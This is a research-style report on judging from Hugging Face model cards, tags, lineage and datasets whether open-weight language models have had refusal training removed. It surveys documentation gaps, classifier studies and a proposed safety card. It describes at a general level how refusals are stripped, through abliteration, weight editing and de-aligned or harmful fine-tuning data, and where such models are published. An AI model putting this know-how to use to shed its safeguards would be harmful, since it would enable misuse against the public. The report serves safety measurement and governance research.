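# Judging whether an open-weight AI model is uncensored from its metadata, lineage and training data

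## Uncensored models and the public record of a model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are numbers (a small language model has several billion of them) that determine what text the model produces. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can filter requests, ban users or replace the model, but it can't do this for copies that others have downloaded. Anyone with suitable hardware can train a downloaded model further, and some people do so to stop it from refusing harmful requests. The community calls the result "uncensored". Researchers also use this term, and in their studies a "censored" model is one whose refusal training works, not one that is politically censored.

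Most of the sharing happens on the Hugging Face Hub, a public site run by the company Hugging Face. Each model has its own repository, a version-controlled folder that holds its weights and a record of what the model is. The Hub has over 3 million models, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Nobody can easily test them all, so researchers who want to know which models refuse harmful requests mostly infer it from the record. How good their inferences are depends on what uploaders put in the record and on what the researchers mean by "uncensored", which varies between them.

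An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe it requires. Someone who downloads a model therefore gets the weights, usually without the training data, and has to rely on the developer's description for the rest.

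### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A pretrained model has been trained only to continue text. If a user asks it a question, it may answer or write more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers then train it on example requests paired with good responses, after which it follows instructions fairly reliably.

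Refusal training teaches the model to decline some of those instructions. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred, which for a harmful request is a refusal. Direct preference optimisation uses the same sort of comparisons, but without the separate scoring model that the older method trains. Developers often teach helpfulness and refusal in the same training run.

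The two are still separable. Mistral AI's *Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1* card describes a model that the French company fine-tuned on public conversation datasets, and the card states that the model has no moderation mechanisms. It follows instructions, and its developer made no claim to have taught it to refuse any. (It may have picked up a few refusals by accident, since public conversation data often contains replies from commercial chatbots, refusals included.)

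### How people make new models from old ones

Pretraining is expensive, so most uploaders start from a model that someone else has trained, called the parent model. They can then proceed in four main ways.

- Fine-tuning trains the parent further on new data.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- Quantising stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, so that it runs on smaller machines.
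- Direct weight editing changes selected weights by calculation, without a training dataset, and uploaders who use it to suppress refusals often tag the result "abliterated".

These methods can be applied one after another. For example, one person might fine-tune a model, another might merge the fine-tune with another model, and a third might upload quantised copies of the merge in several sizes. The chain of parents and changes is the model's lineage.

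*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces UFinder, a classifier that combines a model's card text with its lineage. It labelled 11,598 models on the Hub as uncensored. Of these, 8,644, or about three in four, were quantised copies of existing models, so the number of distinct uncensored models is much smaller than 11,598. The researchers traced another 1,620 to training or fine-tuning, 744 to merging and 548 to weight editing.

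### Three meanings of "uncensored"

Lin and colleagues define uncensored models as those without proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, which are "therefore" capable of generating harmful content. This definition combines a fact about how someone made the model with a claim about what the model does. Separating the two is useful because "uncensored" can mean at least three things.

"Uncensored" can mean that somebody deliberately removed a model's refusals. Daredevil-8B-abliterated is an example whose maker edited the weights for that purpose. Refusals can also be removed from the training data. A de-aligned dataset is one whose maker has filtered out refusals and ethical caveats, so a model trained on it has few refusals to imitate.

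"Uncensored" can mean that nobody trained the model to refuse. This is true of every purely pretrained model, and of instruction-following models whose developers stopped before refusal training. It does not imply that anyone intended harm.

"Uncensored" can also mean that the model actually answers harmful requests. Only testing can establish this, and the result is a rate. When Lin and colleagues gave harmful prompts to a sample of models they had labelled uncensored, the models responded without refusing to 89% of the malware prompts but only 40% of those about adult content. A researcher who wants a single label has to decide which requests count and choose a cutoff, since the rates have no natural one.

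Whether Mistral-7B-v0.1 is uncensored depends on which meaning of the word is used. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B v0.1* card, it is "a pretrained base model and therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". The model is uncensored if the word means that refusals were never trained, but not if it means that somebody removed them, since there were none to remove.

If "uncensored" means that a model answers harmful requests, the label depends on how the tester scores the output. Lin and colleagues used two measures. The first counted a response as a success if it contained none of 227 known refusal phrases. For the second, two language models rated how harmful the response was, from 1 to 5. A pretrained model that answers a harmful question with a string of further questions would succeed on the first measure but could score close to 1 on the second.

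The study counts Mistral-7B-v0.1, a plain pretrained model, as uncensored, which greatly affects its findings about demand. The model tops the study's list of most-downloaded uncensored models, with almost 20 million downloads. Four more of the top ten are also plain pretrained models: three sizes of GPT-Neo, and GPT-J-6B, all from the research group EleutherAI. Together the five account for about 50 million of the 85 million downloads on that list. A reader who takes "uncensored" to mean "stripped of its refusals" would therefore greatly overestimate the demand for such models.

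There is still a reasonable case for the broad definition, because the study is about cybercrime and a criminal has no reason to care whether a model lost its refusals or never had any. The clearest example is GPT-J-6B, which reportedly powered WormGPT, a chatbot marketed on underground forums. But for estimating what is available to criminals, including pretrained models seems right only if the study keeps them in a separate column, and this one does not.

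If a method infers a model's status from its parent, the label given to Mistral-7B-v0.1 will also affect how the method judges the models made from it. At one point the Hub page for Mistral-7B-v0.1 listed 1,159 adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and 644 fine-tunes. Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, for example, was fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1 on three datasets whose refusals, according to the study, had been deliberately removed. The model itself had never had refusal training at any stage.

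### The record, field by field

The main part of a model's record is its model card, a file named README.md. The card opens with a structured header, where each line gives a field and its value, and continues in free text. Uploaders write most of it, but some training software fills in header fields at upload, and the Hub determines a few details automatically. None of it is compulsory. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that uploaders can publish a model without a card, or with only some of the recommended sections. The header fields in the table come from Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide.

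| Part of the record | What it holds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Repository name | Account name, then a title | The uploader |
| `tags` | Keywords, with no fixed vocabulary | The uploader; the Hub adds some |
| `base_model` | The parent model, or a list of parents | The uploader or upload software |
| `base_model_relation` | `finetune`, `adapter`, `merge` or `quantized` | The Hub infers it; the uploader can set it |
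| `datasets` | Identifiers of the training datasets | The uploader or upload software |
| `license` | A standard licence, or "other" with a name and link | The uploader |
| `config.json` | Architecture and technical settings | Usually the software that saved the weights |
| Card text | Description, uses, limits, training, evaluation | The uploader |

Readers can often learn more from a model's name than from any other single item. A late-October 2026 copy of Hugging Face's *Models* page listed orcarouter/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017-abliterated-GGUF among its trending models. From left to right, the name gives the account, the parent model, the method for suppressing refusals and a file format common for quantised copies. Four of the thirty trending names contained "uncensored" or "abliterated", including that of one image model. But uploaders can choose any name, and RecursiveSI/flint, at the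 top of the same list, gives no information about parentage or refusals.

Tags also need care because it isn't always clear who added them. The Hub computes most tags from the card's header and adds others automatically, for instance when the card links to a research paper. One tag, `not-for-all-audiences`, puts a warning in front of the model page. Lin and colleagues found it on 1,916 of their 11,598 uncensored models and took it as a sign that Hugging Face had flagged those models for breaking its content policy. But Hugging Face says uploaders can add the tag to their own cards, so the count may reflect uploaders labelling their own models at least as much as Hugging Face enforcing its policy.

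On Hugging Face, the `base_model` field names a model's parent, which may itself have been fine-tuned. This can confuse readers, because much technical writing, including Mistral AI's card, uses "base model" to mean a pretrained model with no instruction training. The guide's example of a `base_model` is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model that its developers had already fine-tuned from Mistral-7B-v0.1. The listed parent may therefore have full refusal training, or an earlier uploader may have already removed it. To learn whether any earlier model had refusal training, a researcher has to follow the field from parent to parent until the chain ends.

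The four values of `base_model_relation` only partly match the four ways of making models. Fine-tuning has two values, because `adapter` covers the case where the uploader publishes only the add-on weights and the user loads them together with the parent. Direct weight editing has no value of its own, so a weight-edited model has to appear under some other relation or none. A researcher who filters by relation alone cannot separate it from an ordinary fine-tune, and has to look for evidence of the edit in the name, the tags or the text.

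The Hub links each `datasets` entry to the dataset's page if it hosts the data, so a reader can check what the model learned from. The licence seldom bears directly on refusals, but it can hint at the parent model when a company has written a licence for one family of models.

An uploader has less freedom to leave the configuration file vague, because software needs it to load the model. The file states the architecture, and Lin and colleagues also took parent names from it. The most common architecture among their uncensored models was Llama, originally Meta's, with 2,820 models. The architecture narrows the list of possible parents, but it cannot show whether anyone trained the model to refuse, since a model with refusal training and its edited copy can have identical configurations.

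Hugging Face recommends that the free text of a model card include sections on the model's description, intended uses and limits, training data, training procedure and evaluation results. A careful uploader might mention refusal training in several of these. The header has no field for it, which is the basic reason researchers have to infer whether a model is uncensored instead of looking it up.

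### Why researchers read records instead of running models

Lin and colleagues reject testing every model on the Hub by downloading it and sending it harmful requests, because this would take too long. Citing a 2023 Hugging Face post on deployment, they estimate that installing a model takes at least ten minutes, and they put the number of models in June 2024 at about 700,000. Installing them all on one machine would take at least 7 million minutes, or a little over 13 years, not including the time needed to run prompts.

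The Hub has since grown more than fourfold. Its counter showed 3,192,960 models in the late-October copy of the Hugging Face page. At the same ten minutes each, they would take about 61 years. Language models alone would take less time, since the counter also includes image, speech and other models. But ten minutes is surely too little for the largest models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 has 763 billion parameters, and even at one byte each the weights fill 763 gigabytes, far more than a desktop graphics card can hold.

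A hundred machines working in parallel would have got through the installations of 2024 in about seven weeks, so the work is possible but expensive. A large company could pay for it, but an academic group generally could not. Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 models and ran behavioural tests on 106.

Usage on the Hub is also very uneven, which for some purposes weakens the argument that testing models takes too long. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, summarised a Hugging Face survey from that summer, when the Hub had 2.96 million models. About 44,000 repositories, or 1.5% of the total, accounted for 99.2% of downloads. One machine could install them all in about ten months. Someone who cares mainly about widely used models could test those directly and treat metadata as a supplement.

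The same survey found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A model that obscure is unlikely to have a published test or even a user's comment, so what its uploader wrote may be the only evidence.

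## What model records leave out

Many uploaders write very little about their models. In recent studies, the share of models with safety documentation ranges from 2% to 75%, mostly because the researchers counted different models and accepted different things as documentation.

### Missing cards and missing parents

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the metadata and card text of the 1.86 million models then on the Hub and found that 67% had a card. The median card was 238 words long, but the shortest was 11 characters, so a model can have a card and still be almost undocumented.

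*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models of January 2026 and found that 498 (99.6%) had a model card. This is compatible with the 67%, since 500 models are far too few to change the average for the whole Hub.

A third figure, that 60% of models lack documentation, is harder to reconcile with these. It comes from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), which analysed over 800,000 models and found that at least 36% had no card. The paper then used a language model, Llama 3, to read the remaining cards and found that about 35% of those contained nothing useful about the pretrained model behind the upload. Together the two groups made up about 60% of all models.

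In 2025, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues wrote in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that over 60% of models had no documentation at all, citing the 2024 paper among others. Elsewhere in the same paper, they put the share without a card at over 50%. Both figures are well above the 33% that Laufer and colleagues counted that year, which is close to the original 36%. The most likely explanation is that Horwitz and colleagues left out half of the earlier definition. The 60% also includes cards that don't help to trace a model's ancestry, so about a third is the better estimate for missing cards.

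Even a card that mentions ancestry may not name the parent. In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues inspected 500 random cards by hand and found that many named only the pretrained model at the root of the family. They estimated that fewer than 165,000 of the 800,000 models, or about one in five, named the actual parent. The Atlas paper's figure is similar, at under 30%.

The model that a fine-tune was directly made from is a much better guide to whether it will refuse requests than the original model in its lineage. Suppose someone fine-tunes an abliterated copy of a Llama chat model and writes only that the result is "based on Llama". A researcher who follows this record will find Meta's model, which has refusal training, and miss the abliteration that suppressed its refusals.

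Uploaders declare a model's parent in the header of its card, so the card and the parent are usually missing together. Laufer and colleagues found that models in recorded families almost always have a card, while missing cards are far more common among models with no recorded relatives. Many of these models probably have parents that nobody declared. Family trees built from metadata omit those links, although researchers can sometimes identify a parent by comparing weights.

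Some influences would be missing even if every uploader filled in `base_model` correctly. A developer can train a model on another model's answers, and the new model may pick up the other's refusal patterns and style. The field doesn't cover this relationship because no weights were copied. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem" and note that developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way.

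### Missing training data

The largest recent count of dataset documentation is in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of what went into a model, for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They used an open-source program from OWASP, a software-security organisation, that copies information from a model's metadata and card into standard fields. The program found dataset information for 39% of the models.

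The share can be much lower among small derivatives. For *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) looked for well-documented public fine-tunes on which to test a patch that strengthens refusals. They collected 1,253 fine-tunes and adapters of Llama-3.2-1B, one of Meta's smallest language models, from a January 2026 snapshot.

They first filtered the cards by keyword, keeping the 521 that contained terms about fine-tuning or safety, such as "dpo" or "refusal". They then used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to check whether each remaining card documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measure. The model classified 148 cards as documenting the dataset and 60 as documenting safety, which is 12% and 5% of the models collected. Only 24 cards were classified as documenting all four.

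| Parent family | Derivatives collected | Cards kept by the filter | Dataset documented | Safety intent or measure documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 521 | 148 | 60 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 388 | 112 | 41 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 324 | 230 | 47 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 549 | 159 | 55 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 815 | 324 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 57 | 12 |

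The filter removed 732 of the 1,253 Llama-3.2-1B records, which were never passed to the judge. If one of those cards named a dataset but used none of the filter's terms, it was counted as undocumented, so the true number of documented models is probably somewhat higher than 148. The judge was also a fairly small model and must have made some mistakes, but neither problem seems large enough to change the overall picture. Datasets were documented more often for derivatives of the two larger models, at 24% in the Llama-3.1-8B family and 43% in the Qwen3.5-27B family, which has far fewer derivatives.

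A dataset field may be filled in without identifying any dataset. Laufer and colleagues found that the most common entry across the Hub was `imagefolder`, the generic name that Hugging Face's software gives to a local folder of images. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), started from 456,545 ready-to-use models that were on the Hub in June 2024 and looked for training data that the developers had released there. They could obtain its size for only 17,260 models, or about 4%. For the rest, a researcher would usually have had no data to check for missing refusals.

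### Missing safety measures and tests

Chakraborti and colleagues also reported the lowest figure for safety documentation. They checked whether developers had filled in the model card's section on bias, risks and limitations, and 2.2% had. Some training software automatically creates this section with placeholders such as "More information needed". The researchers removed these placeholders before counting, which they note gave a much lower share than earlier work had reported.

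Erfan and colleagues' program found a safety-risk assessment for 9.8% of the models they examined and a statement of technical limitations for 16.7%. It also found a description for nearly every model, but only 211 of the 97,940 contained anything beyond placeholder text. The program found an intended use for none of the models, which is hard to believe because Hugging Face recommends a section on it. Erfan and colleagues warn that the program's extraction logic may affect which fields appear, so the 9.8% could also be too low.

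At the other extreme, Chae and colleagues report that 75.2% of the top 500 models had safety-specific fields. This figure appears to rest on a keyword search with very broad keywords. The list for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes `capabilit*`, where the asterisk stands for any ending, and the list for information security includes "capabilities". A card that mentions a model's "coding capabilities" would count under both headings, the two most common in the study. The list for environmental impact includes `environment*`, so instructions for setting up a Python environment would count too.

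| Study | Models counted | What counted as safety documentation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded | Apparently, any safety keyword in the card | 75.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | A risk assessment that the program could extract | 9.8% |
| Han and Takahashi | 2,688 derivatives of four small models | A yes from the judge on safety intent or measures | 5.5% |
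| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 ready-to-use models | A risk section with more than placeholder text | 2.2% |

The shares fall as the criterion becomes stricter and as the sample includes more obscure models. The lower figures are much more relevant than the 75% for labeling models across the whole Hub.

None of these studies counted statements about refusal training specifically. Han and Takahashi's question comes closest, but a model card can count as documenting safety because its author announced that the safety training was removed. In their table of models selected for testing, the safety note for an abliterated copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reads "Yes. Refusal removal".

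Test results would be better evidence than statements of intent, but few uploaders provide them. Of the models that Chakraborti and colleagues examined, only 15.9% had any reported evaluation, and this includes ordinary accuracy scores, which don't measure refusals. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of warnings such as "may generate harmful content", with no description of what the developer tested. Such a warning can't be used to distinguish a model that refuses most harmful requests from one that refuses none, because it is true of both.

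### Why the gaps are not random

What a model's record leaves out depends on its developer's habits, so researchers can't assume that findings from well-documented models apply to the rest. Chae and colleagues found that model cards from the same developer closely resemble each other, and that Meta's and Google's cards contain many more safety-related terms than those from Alibaba's Qwen team. A model's downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these terms its card contained.

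That result holds among the top 500 models, all of which are popular. Across the wider Hub, the gap between 99.6% and 67% in the share of models with a card suggests some connection between popularity and documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues analysed 7,092 models whose size and training data they could establish, and found that models with more likes were slightly more likely to document risks. That effect disappeared in a simpler version of their analysis, but the effect of team size remained. The developer is therefore a better guide to documentation than popularity, which is a weak guide at best.

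Developers who document one thing also tend to document others. In the same analysis, the odds of risk documentation were about two and a half times as high for models with a reported evaluation. The bills of materials have a similar pattern. Based on Erfan and colleagues' counts, 16% of the models with a declared dataset had a safety-risk assessment, compared with 6% of the other models. About 56,000 models, or 57% of the total, had neither a declared dataset nor an assessment. This is a problem for methods that combine several kinds of evidence, because a model that lacks one kind will often lack the others.

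A model that performs well may still have an incomplete card. In a separate analysis of 789 language models on a public leaderboard ranked by accuracy, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the odds that developers had documented a model's risks were about half as high with each additional standard deviation of accuracy. They suggest that competition for rank draws developers' attention away from safety, which seems plausible, although the data show only a correlation.

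Documentation also gets shorter as people make new models from old ones. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, a loss of some 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivative models had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not of merges or quantised copies, so they probably come from the training software. Such software can reliably fill in the name of a parent model or dataset, but it can't determine whether the uploader meant to keep the model's refusals.

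Licences also changed in 15% of 320,065 links between parent and child models, usually from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. When a child's licence differed from a Gemma parent's, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. A researcher who searched for Gemma derivatives by licence would miss these models. Laufer and colleagues infer that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement, but many uploaders may have picked a familiar licence without reading the original.

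Records are therefore thinnest for models many steps removed from the original, where people have had the most opportunities to remove refusals.

### Treating missing evidence as evidence of refusals

Some methods label a model censored unless its record shows signs that someone removed the refusals. With gaps this large, most of those "censored" labels will reflect missing information. For example, 1,105 of the 1,253 Llama-3.2-1B derivatives have no documented dataset, so a method that relied only on documented datasets would label all 1,105 censored by default.

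A method can have high precision and accuracy and still miss most uncensored models. Suppose that 200 of the 1,253 models are uncensored, and that their makers document datasets at the same 12% rate as everyone else. Even if the method judges every documented dataset correctly, it finds only about 24 of the 200. Its precision, the share of flagged models that are uncensored, is 100%. Its overall accuracy is 86%, because most models are censored and "censored" is the default label. But its recall, the share of uncensored models that it finds, is only 12%, so a count of uncensored models based on its results would be too low by a factor of about eight.

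The real rate for uncensored models could be higher or lower than 12%. An uploader who strips a model's refusals for other people's use has reason to advertise it, since users search for words like "uncensored". A record without such words is therefore some evidence that nobody deliberately removed the refusals. It is much weaker evidence that the model didn't lose them by accident. Fine-tuning for an ordinary task can erode refusal training unintentionally, as Han and Takahashi point out, and an uploader who hasn't noticed can't report it.

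Six of the 14 models in the researchers' main study had cards with no safety note. One is a version of Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned on a dataset called `sft-harm-data`. But another, Vikhr-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, is an ordinary instruction-following model that scored better on their safety tests than Meta's own chat model.

The obvious correction is a third label, "unknown", for models whose records contain no relevant evidence. Researchers may be reluctant to use it because it would be by far the most common label in many populations, but it would show how many models can't be classified from their records. A count of uncensored models based on records should be presented as a minimum unless researchers have also tested a sample of the models they didn't flag.

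### A proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose to fill the gaps with a safety card, a standard form that developers would publish with their weights. In its heritage section, developers would give the exact parent model and version, and state whether they merged models and how. They would also name any model whose answers or judgements they used in training, even if they copied none of its weights, and state whether this shaped the new model's refusals.

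The next section covers "alignment provenance", meaning how the model acquired its safety behaviour. For each stage of training, including preference training and safety-specific tuning, the developer marks whether they used it and whether the feedback came from people or an AI system. A "no" beside safety-specific tuning would help researchers separate models that nobody trained to refuse from models whose makers didn't mention such training, a distinction the present header can't show.

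A third part of the form records how the model behaved in tests, with rows for direct harmful requests, paraphrased requests, role-play, gradual escalation over several turns, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The sample entry for direct requests is a refusal rate of 95%. Developers also give the size of the test set, who or what judged the answers, and the date. Anyone who fine-tunes or merges the model is supposed to run the tests again and replace the old card, because safety properties don't carry over automatically.

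If developers filled in these fields, readers would have to guess much less about refusals. Oddly, though, the form lists ways of adding safety training but has no row for removing it. A developer who had edited the weights to suppress refusals would have to mention it in free text or leave it to show up in the test results. Many models on the Hub were made with such edits, so an explicit field seems worth adding.

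The larger difficulty is getting people to complete the form. It has eight numbered sections after a statement of scope, while the median model card today is 238 words. Individuals uploaded about 88% of the ready-to-use models that Chakraborti and colleagues studied, and few individuals have the time or equipment for repeated safety tests. Legal pressure is also weak. The EU's AI Act exempts most free and open-source models from the relevant documentation duties, and California's law on frontier AI applies only to developers of extremely large models.

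In their Atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues argue that forcing model creators to document their work is "doomed to fail". They compare it to code documentation, which everyone recommends and few people write, and add that new rules would do nothing for the millions of models already online. They have an interest in this conclusion, since they advocate inferring the missing facts from the weights. But the licence changes support their argument, since many uploaders evidently don't pass on even the licence terms they are obliged to pass on.

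Chae and colleagues recognise that developers may report selectively. They propose that the safety card should agree with the model's licence and acceptable use policy, which makes a one-sided account harder to maintain, and that outside audits and checks by the hosting platform could support the card. This may work for companies with a reputation to protect. It would do little about an anonymous uploader who removes a model's refusals and wants to hide it, because that person can leave the card blank or copy the parent model's answers. Someone else would have to check the card to expose a false entry, and checking an entry about refusals means running the model.

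The heritage fields are more likely to improve than the rest of the form, because software could complete many of them. Training programs already write part of the card for many fine-tunes, and they generally have the names of the parent model and the dataset when training runs. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could pass this information automatically from parent to child and that developers could sign their cards cryptographically. This would mostly help with careless uploaders, who probably leave far more of the gaps than uploaders with something to hide.

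## Labelling models from names, tags and card text

Developers may eventually fill in something like the safety card, but for now anyone counting uncensored models has to rely on what uploaders have already written. The simplest method is to search the Hub for words such as "uncensored" and count the results. A more careful method has a language model read each result and discard false matches.

### Searching for keywords

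Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, used the simpler method, a script that queried the Hub for models whose name, tags or card contained any of 18 terms. Some terms, such as "uncensored", "decensor" and "abliterat*", refer fairly directly to missing refusals. Others, such as "unlock*", "freed", "unsafe" and "roleplay", are much broader. The script ran each term separately and stored the model names it returned, so others could check which term had returned which model.

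The script then merged the lists, removed duplicates and fetched the metadata of each remaining model. The study covers only models that generate text, so the next step was a filter for model type, with rules that applied in order:

1. Drop repositories whose declared task is something else, such as image generation or text-to-speech.
2. Keep those with the declared task "text-generation".
3. Keep those with "gguf" (the usual file format for quantised copies) or a similar marker in the name or tags.
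4. Drop those with a name or tag that contains a fragment typical of another model type, such as "bert" or "diffusion".
5. Drop those whose configuration file declares such an architecture.
6. Keep everything else.

By the cutoff date, 9 September 2025, this procedure had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. The rules can make minor errors. For example, rule 4 as written would wrongly remove an unlabelled model from an account called "albert". The larger problem is that none of the six rules concerns refusals. They establish that a repository holds a text-generating model, but the keyword is the only evidence that anyone removed the model's refusals, and some keywords are stronger evidence than others.

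| Search term | What it shows when it describes the model | Other reasons it may appear |
|---|---|---|
| `abliterat*` | Someone edited the weights to suppress refusals | The uploader is comparing the model with an abliterated one |
| `uncensored` | The uploader claims that the model rarely refuses | The word is part of a dataset's name |
| `jailbreak*` | The uploader claims that the model gets around refusals | The developer tested how well the model resists jailbreaks |
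| `unsafe` | The uploader claims that the model has no safeguards | The model's job is to detect unsafe text |
| `roleplay` | The model is good at playing characters | The uploader lists role-play among many uses |
| `unlock*` | Possibly that refusals are gone | "Unlock" is a common word in advertising |

Including "roleplay" as a search term finds some uncensored models that would otherwise be missed. Many people who want violent or sexual role-play look for models without refusals, and the makers of such models don't always write "uncensored" on the card. But the term also matches models that play a shopkeeper in a video game or a partner in a language lesson, and their makers may have left the parent model's refusals in place.

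The study does not break down the 8,608 models by search term, so it is unclear how many matched only "roleplay" or "unlock". Its behavioural tests are little evidence of how such models behave, because 18 of the 20 modified models that Sokhansanj tested have "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names.

### Having a language model sort the results

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security company, added the second step. The survey covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched the Hub with 43 terms that it considered strong signals and 12 whose meaning depends on context, including Chinese and Japanese ones. It also collected every repository from 15 prolific makers of uncensored models and searched the Hub's datasets. These searches returned 17,727 candidates.

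OpenAI's GPT-5 then assigned each candidate to one of five classes.

| Class | Repositories | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored model | 3,471 | 19.6% |
| Compressed redistribution, mostly quantised copies | 8,164 | 46.1% |
| Model merge | 547 | 3.1% |
| Malicious dataset | 178 | 1.0% |
| False positive | 5,367 | 30.3% |

The first four classes add up to the survey's total of 12,360. That total includes the 178 datasets, leaving 12,182 model repositories.

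A model counts as an original only if someone changed its safety behaviour on purpose. By that rule, a plain pretrained model such as Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a false positive, although Lin and colleagues count it as uncensored. None of the five classes is for records with too little information to judge, so GPT-5 had to assign those records to one of the five anyway. 10a Labs found no sign of which technique was used in the metadata of 21% of the originals, or about 730 models. Their labels must be based on something like a name or an unexplained claim. These labels may still be correct, since many uploaders write "uncensored" in a title and never explain what they did.

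The 30% false-positive rate is the share of candidates that GPT-5 judged to be false matches, not GPT-5's own error rate. It doesn't measure the keywords alone, because the candidates also included everything that the 15 prolific makers had published, and some of that was presumably ordinary. Still, it suggests that surveys that stop after the search may overcount. If 30% of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were also false matches, about 6,000 would remain, but the two studies used different terms, so the true figure could be well above or below this.

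10a Labs says openly that it ran the classifier once, compared none of its labels with human judgements, and measured neither precision nor recall. Nobody therefore knows how many of the 12,360 accepted repositories belong in the total, or how many of the 5,367 rejected ones do. A check would have taken little work. If precision was around 90%, labelling 300 of the accepted repositories by hand would have measured it to within three or four percentage points. Labelling a sample of the rejected repositories would have shown how many uncensored models GPT-5 had wrongly rejected. If 5% of its rejections were mistakes, for example, about 270 repositories are missing from the total.

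GPT-5's success at a related task can't replace this check. When Sokhansanj had it judge whether models had complied with harmful requests, it agreed with manual labels on 99.7% of 300 responses. Each response contained everything needed to judge compliance, whereas a model card may omit the fact needed to label the model, and even a more capable judge couldn't recover that fact from the card.

### How card text misleads

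A language model has one clear advantage over keyword search because it can take account of the surrounding sentence. If a developer writes that a model is "not uncensored", or that it resisted most jailbreaks in testing, a keyword search treats both statements as matches, whereas a competent language model should usually interpret both correctly.

A keyword in an entry's name may also be part of another name. Lin and colleagues found that UFinder had wrongly flagged an entry called Bloom-560m-trained-on-Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored-trained-on-Based. "Uncensored" belongs to the name of something used in training, so it doesn't directly describe the entry. It is still relevant, because a model trained on uncensored material may well have learned to answer everything. To judge such a name, a reader has to know what the training material contained.

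A classifier can also mistake a standard disclaimer about a model's output for an admission that the model has no safeguards. According to Lin and colleagues, this happened with many of the models that UFinder wrongly labelled uncensored. Their example is Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which they say was trained for safety with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

That example contains a second error, apparently made by the researchers. Meta publishes the pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B and the chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on separate pages with the same card text, but only the chat model had the safety training that the text describes. The two professionals who prepared the study's reference labels relied on such descriptions and seem to have been misled. UFinder's label for Llama-3.2-1B was probably correct by the study's broad definition, under which Mistral-7B-v0.1 is uncensored.

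The same confusion can affect any model family whose developer writes one card for several versions. The name often resolves it, since developers tend to add "Instruct" or "Chat" to versions trained to follow instructions. A classifier that reads only the body of the card would miss this clue.

Copied cards are harder to handle. Suppose someone edits the weights of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to suppress its refusals and uploads the result with Meta's card unchanged. The card's statements about safety training are still true of the parent but misleading about the new model. The opposite mistake is possible when someone trains an uncensored model to refuse again but keeps the old description. A researcher can catch many of these cases by comparing the card with the parent's. If the two match word for word, the text is evidence only about the parent, and the label should depend on what the uploader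 changed.

Some cards don't mention refusals. Lin and colleagues give the example of ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, whose uploader didn't state whether it had any safeguards. Its name contains none of Sokhansanj's 18 terms. The metadata does list a training dataset known to contain harmful content, toxic-dpo-v0.1, which is a strong clue, but a reader would have to look up the dataset to use it. In tests, about 93% of the model's answers to harmful prompts contained no known refusal phrase.

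UFinder missed OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored, which had no description and no recorded parent or dataset. A plain search of model names would have found it. Keyword matching and a language model both did worse than UFinder overall in the study's comparison, but dropping the name search from a more elaborate method would be a mistake.

Finally, text methods record what uploaders claim about their models, and even a better reading of the text can't show whether those claims are true. "Uncensored" attracts downloads, so uploaders have a reason to use the word for a model that still refuses many requests. Sokhansanj cautions that models in the dataset may refuse certain prompts, even though the study calls them all uncensored. An uploader who wants to avoid attention has a reason not to label an uncensored model as one.

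### The "Not-For-All-Audiences" mark

Tags are tidier than prose, but uploaders invent most of them, and a tag such as "uncensored" is no better verified than the same claim in the card text. "Not-For-All-Audiences" is unusual because Hugging Face gave it a defined meaning and a visible effect. It can therefore look like official evidence, and Lin and colleagues treated the 16.5% of their uncensored models that carry it as flagged for policy violations.

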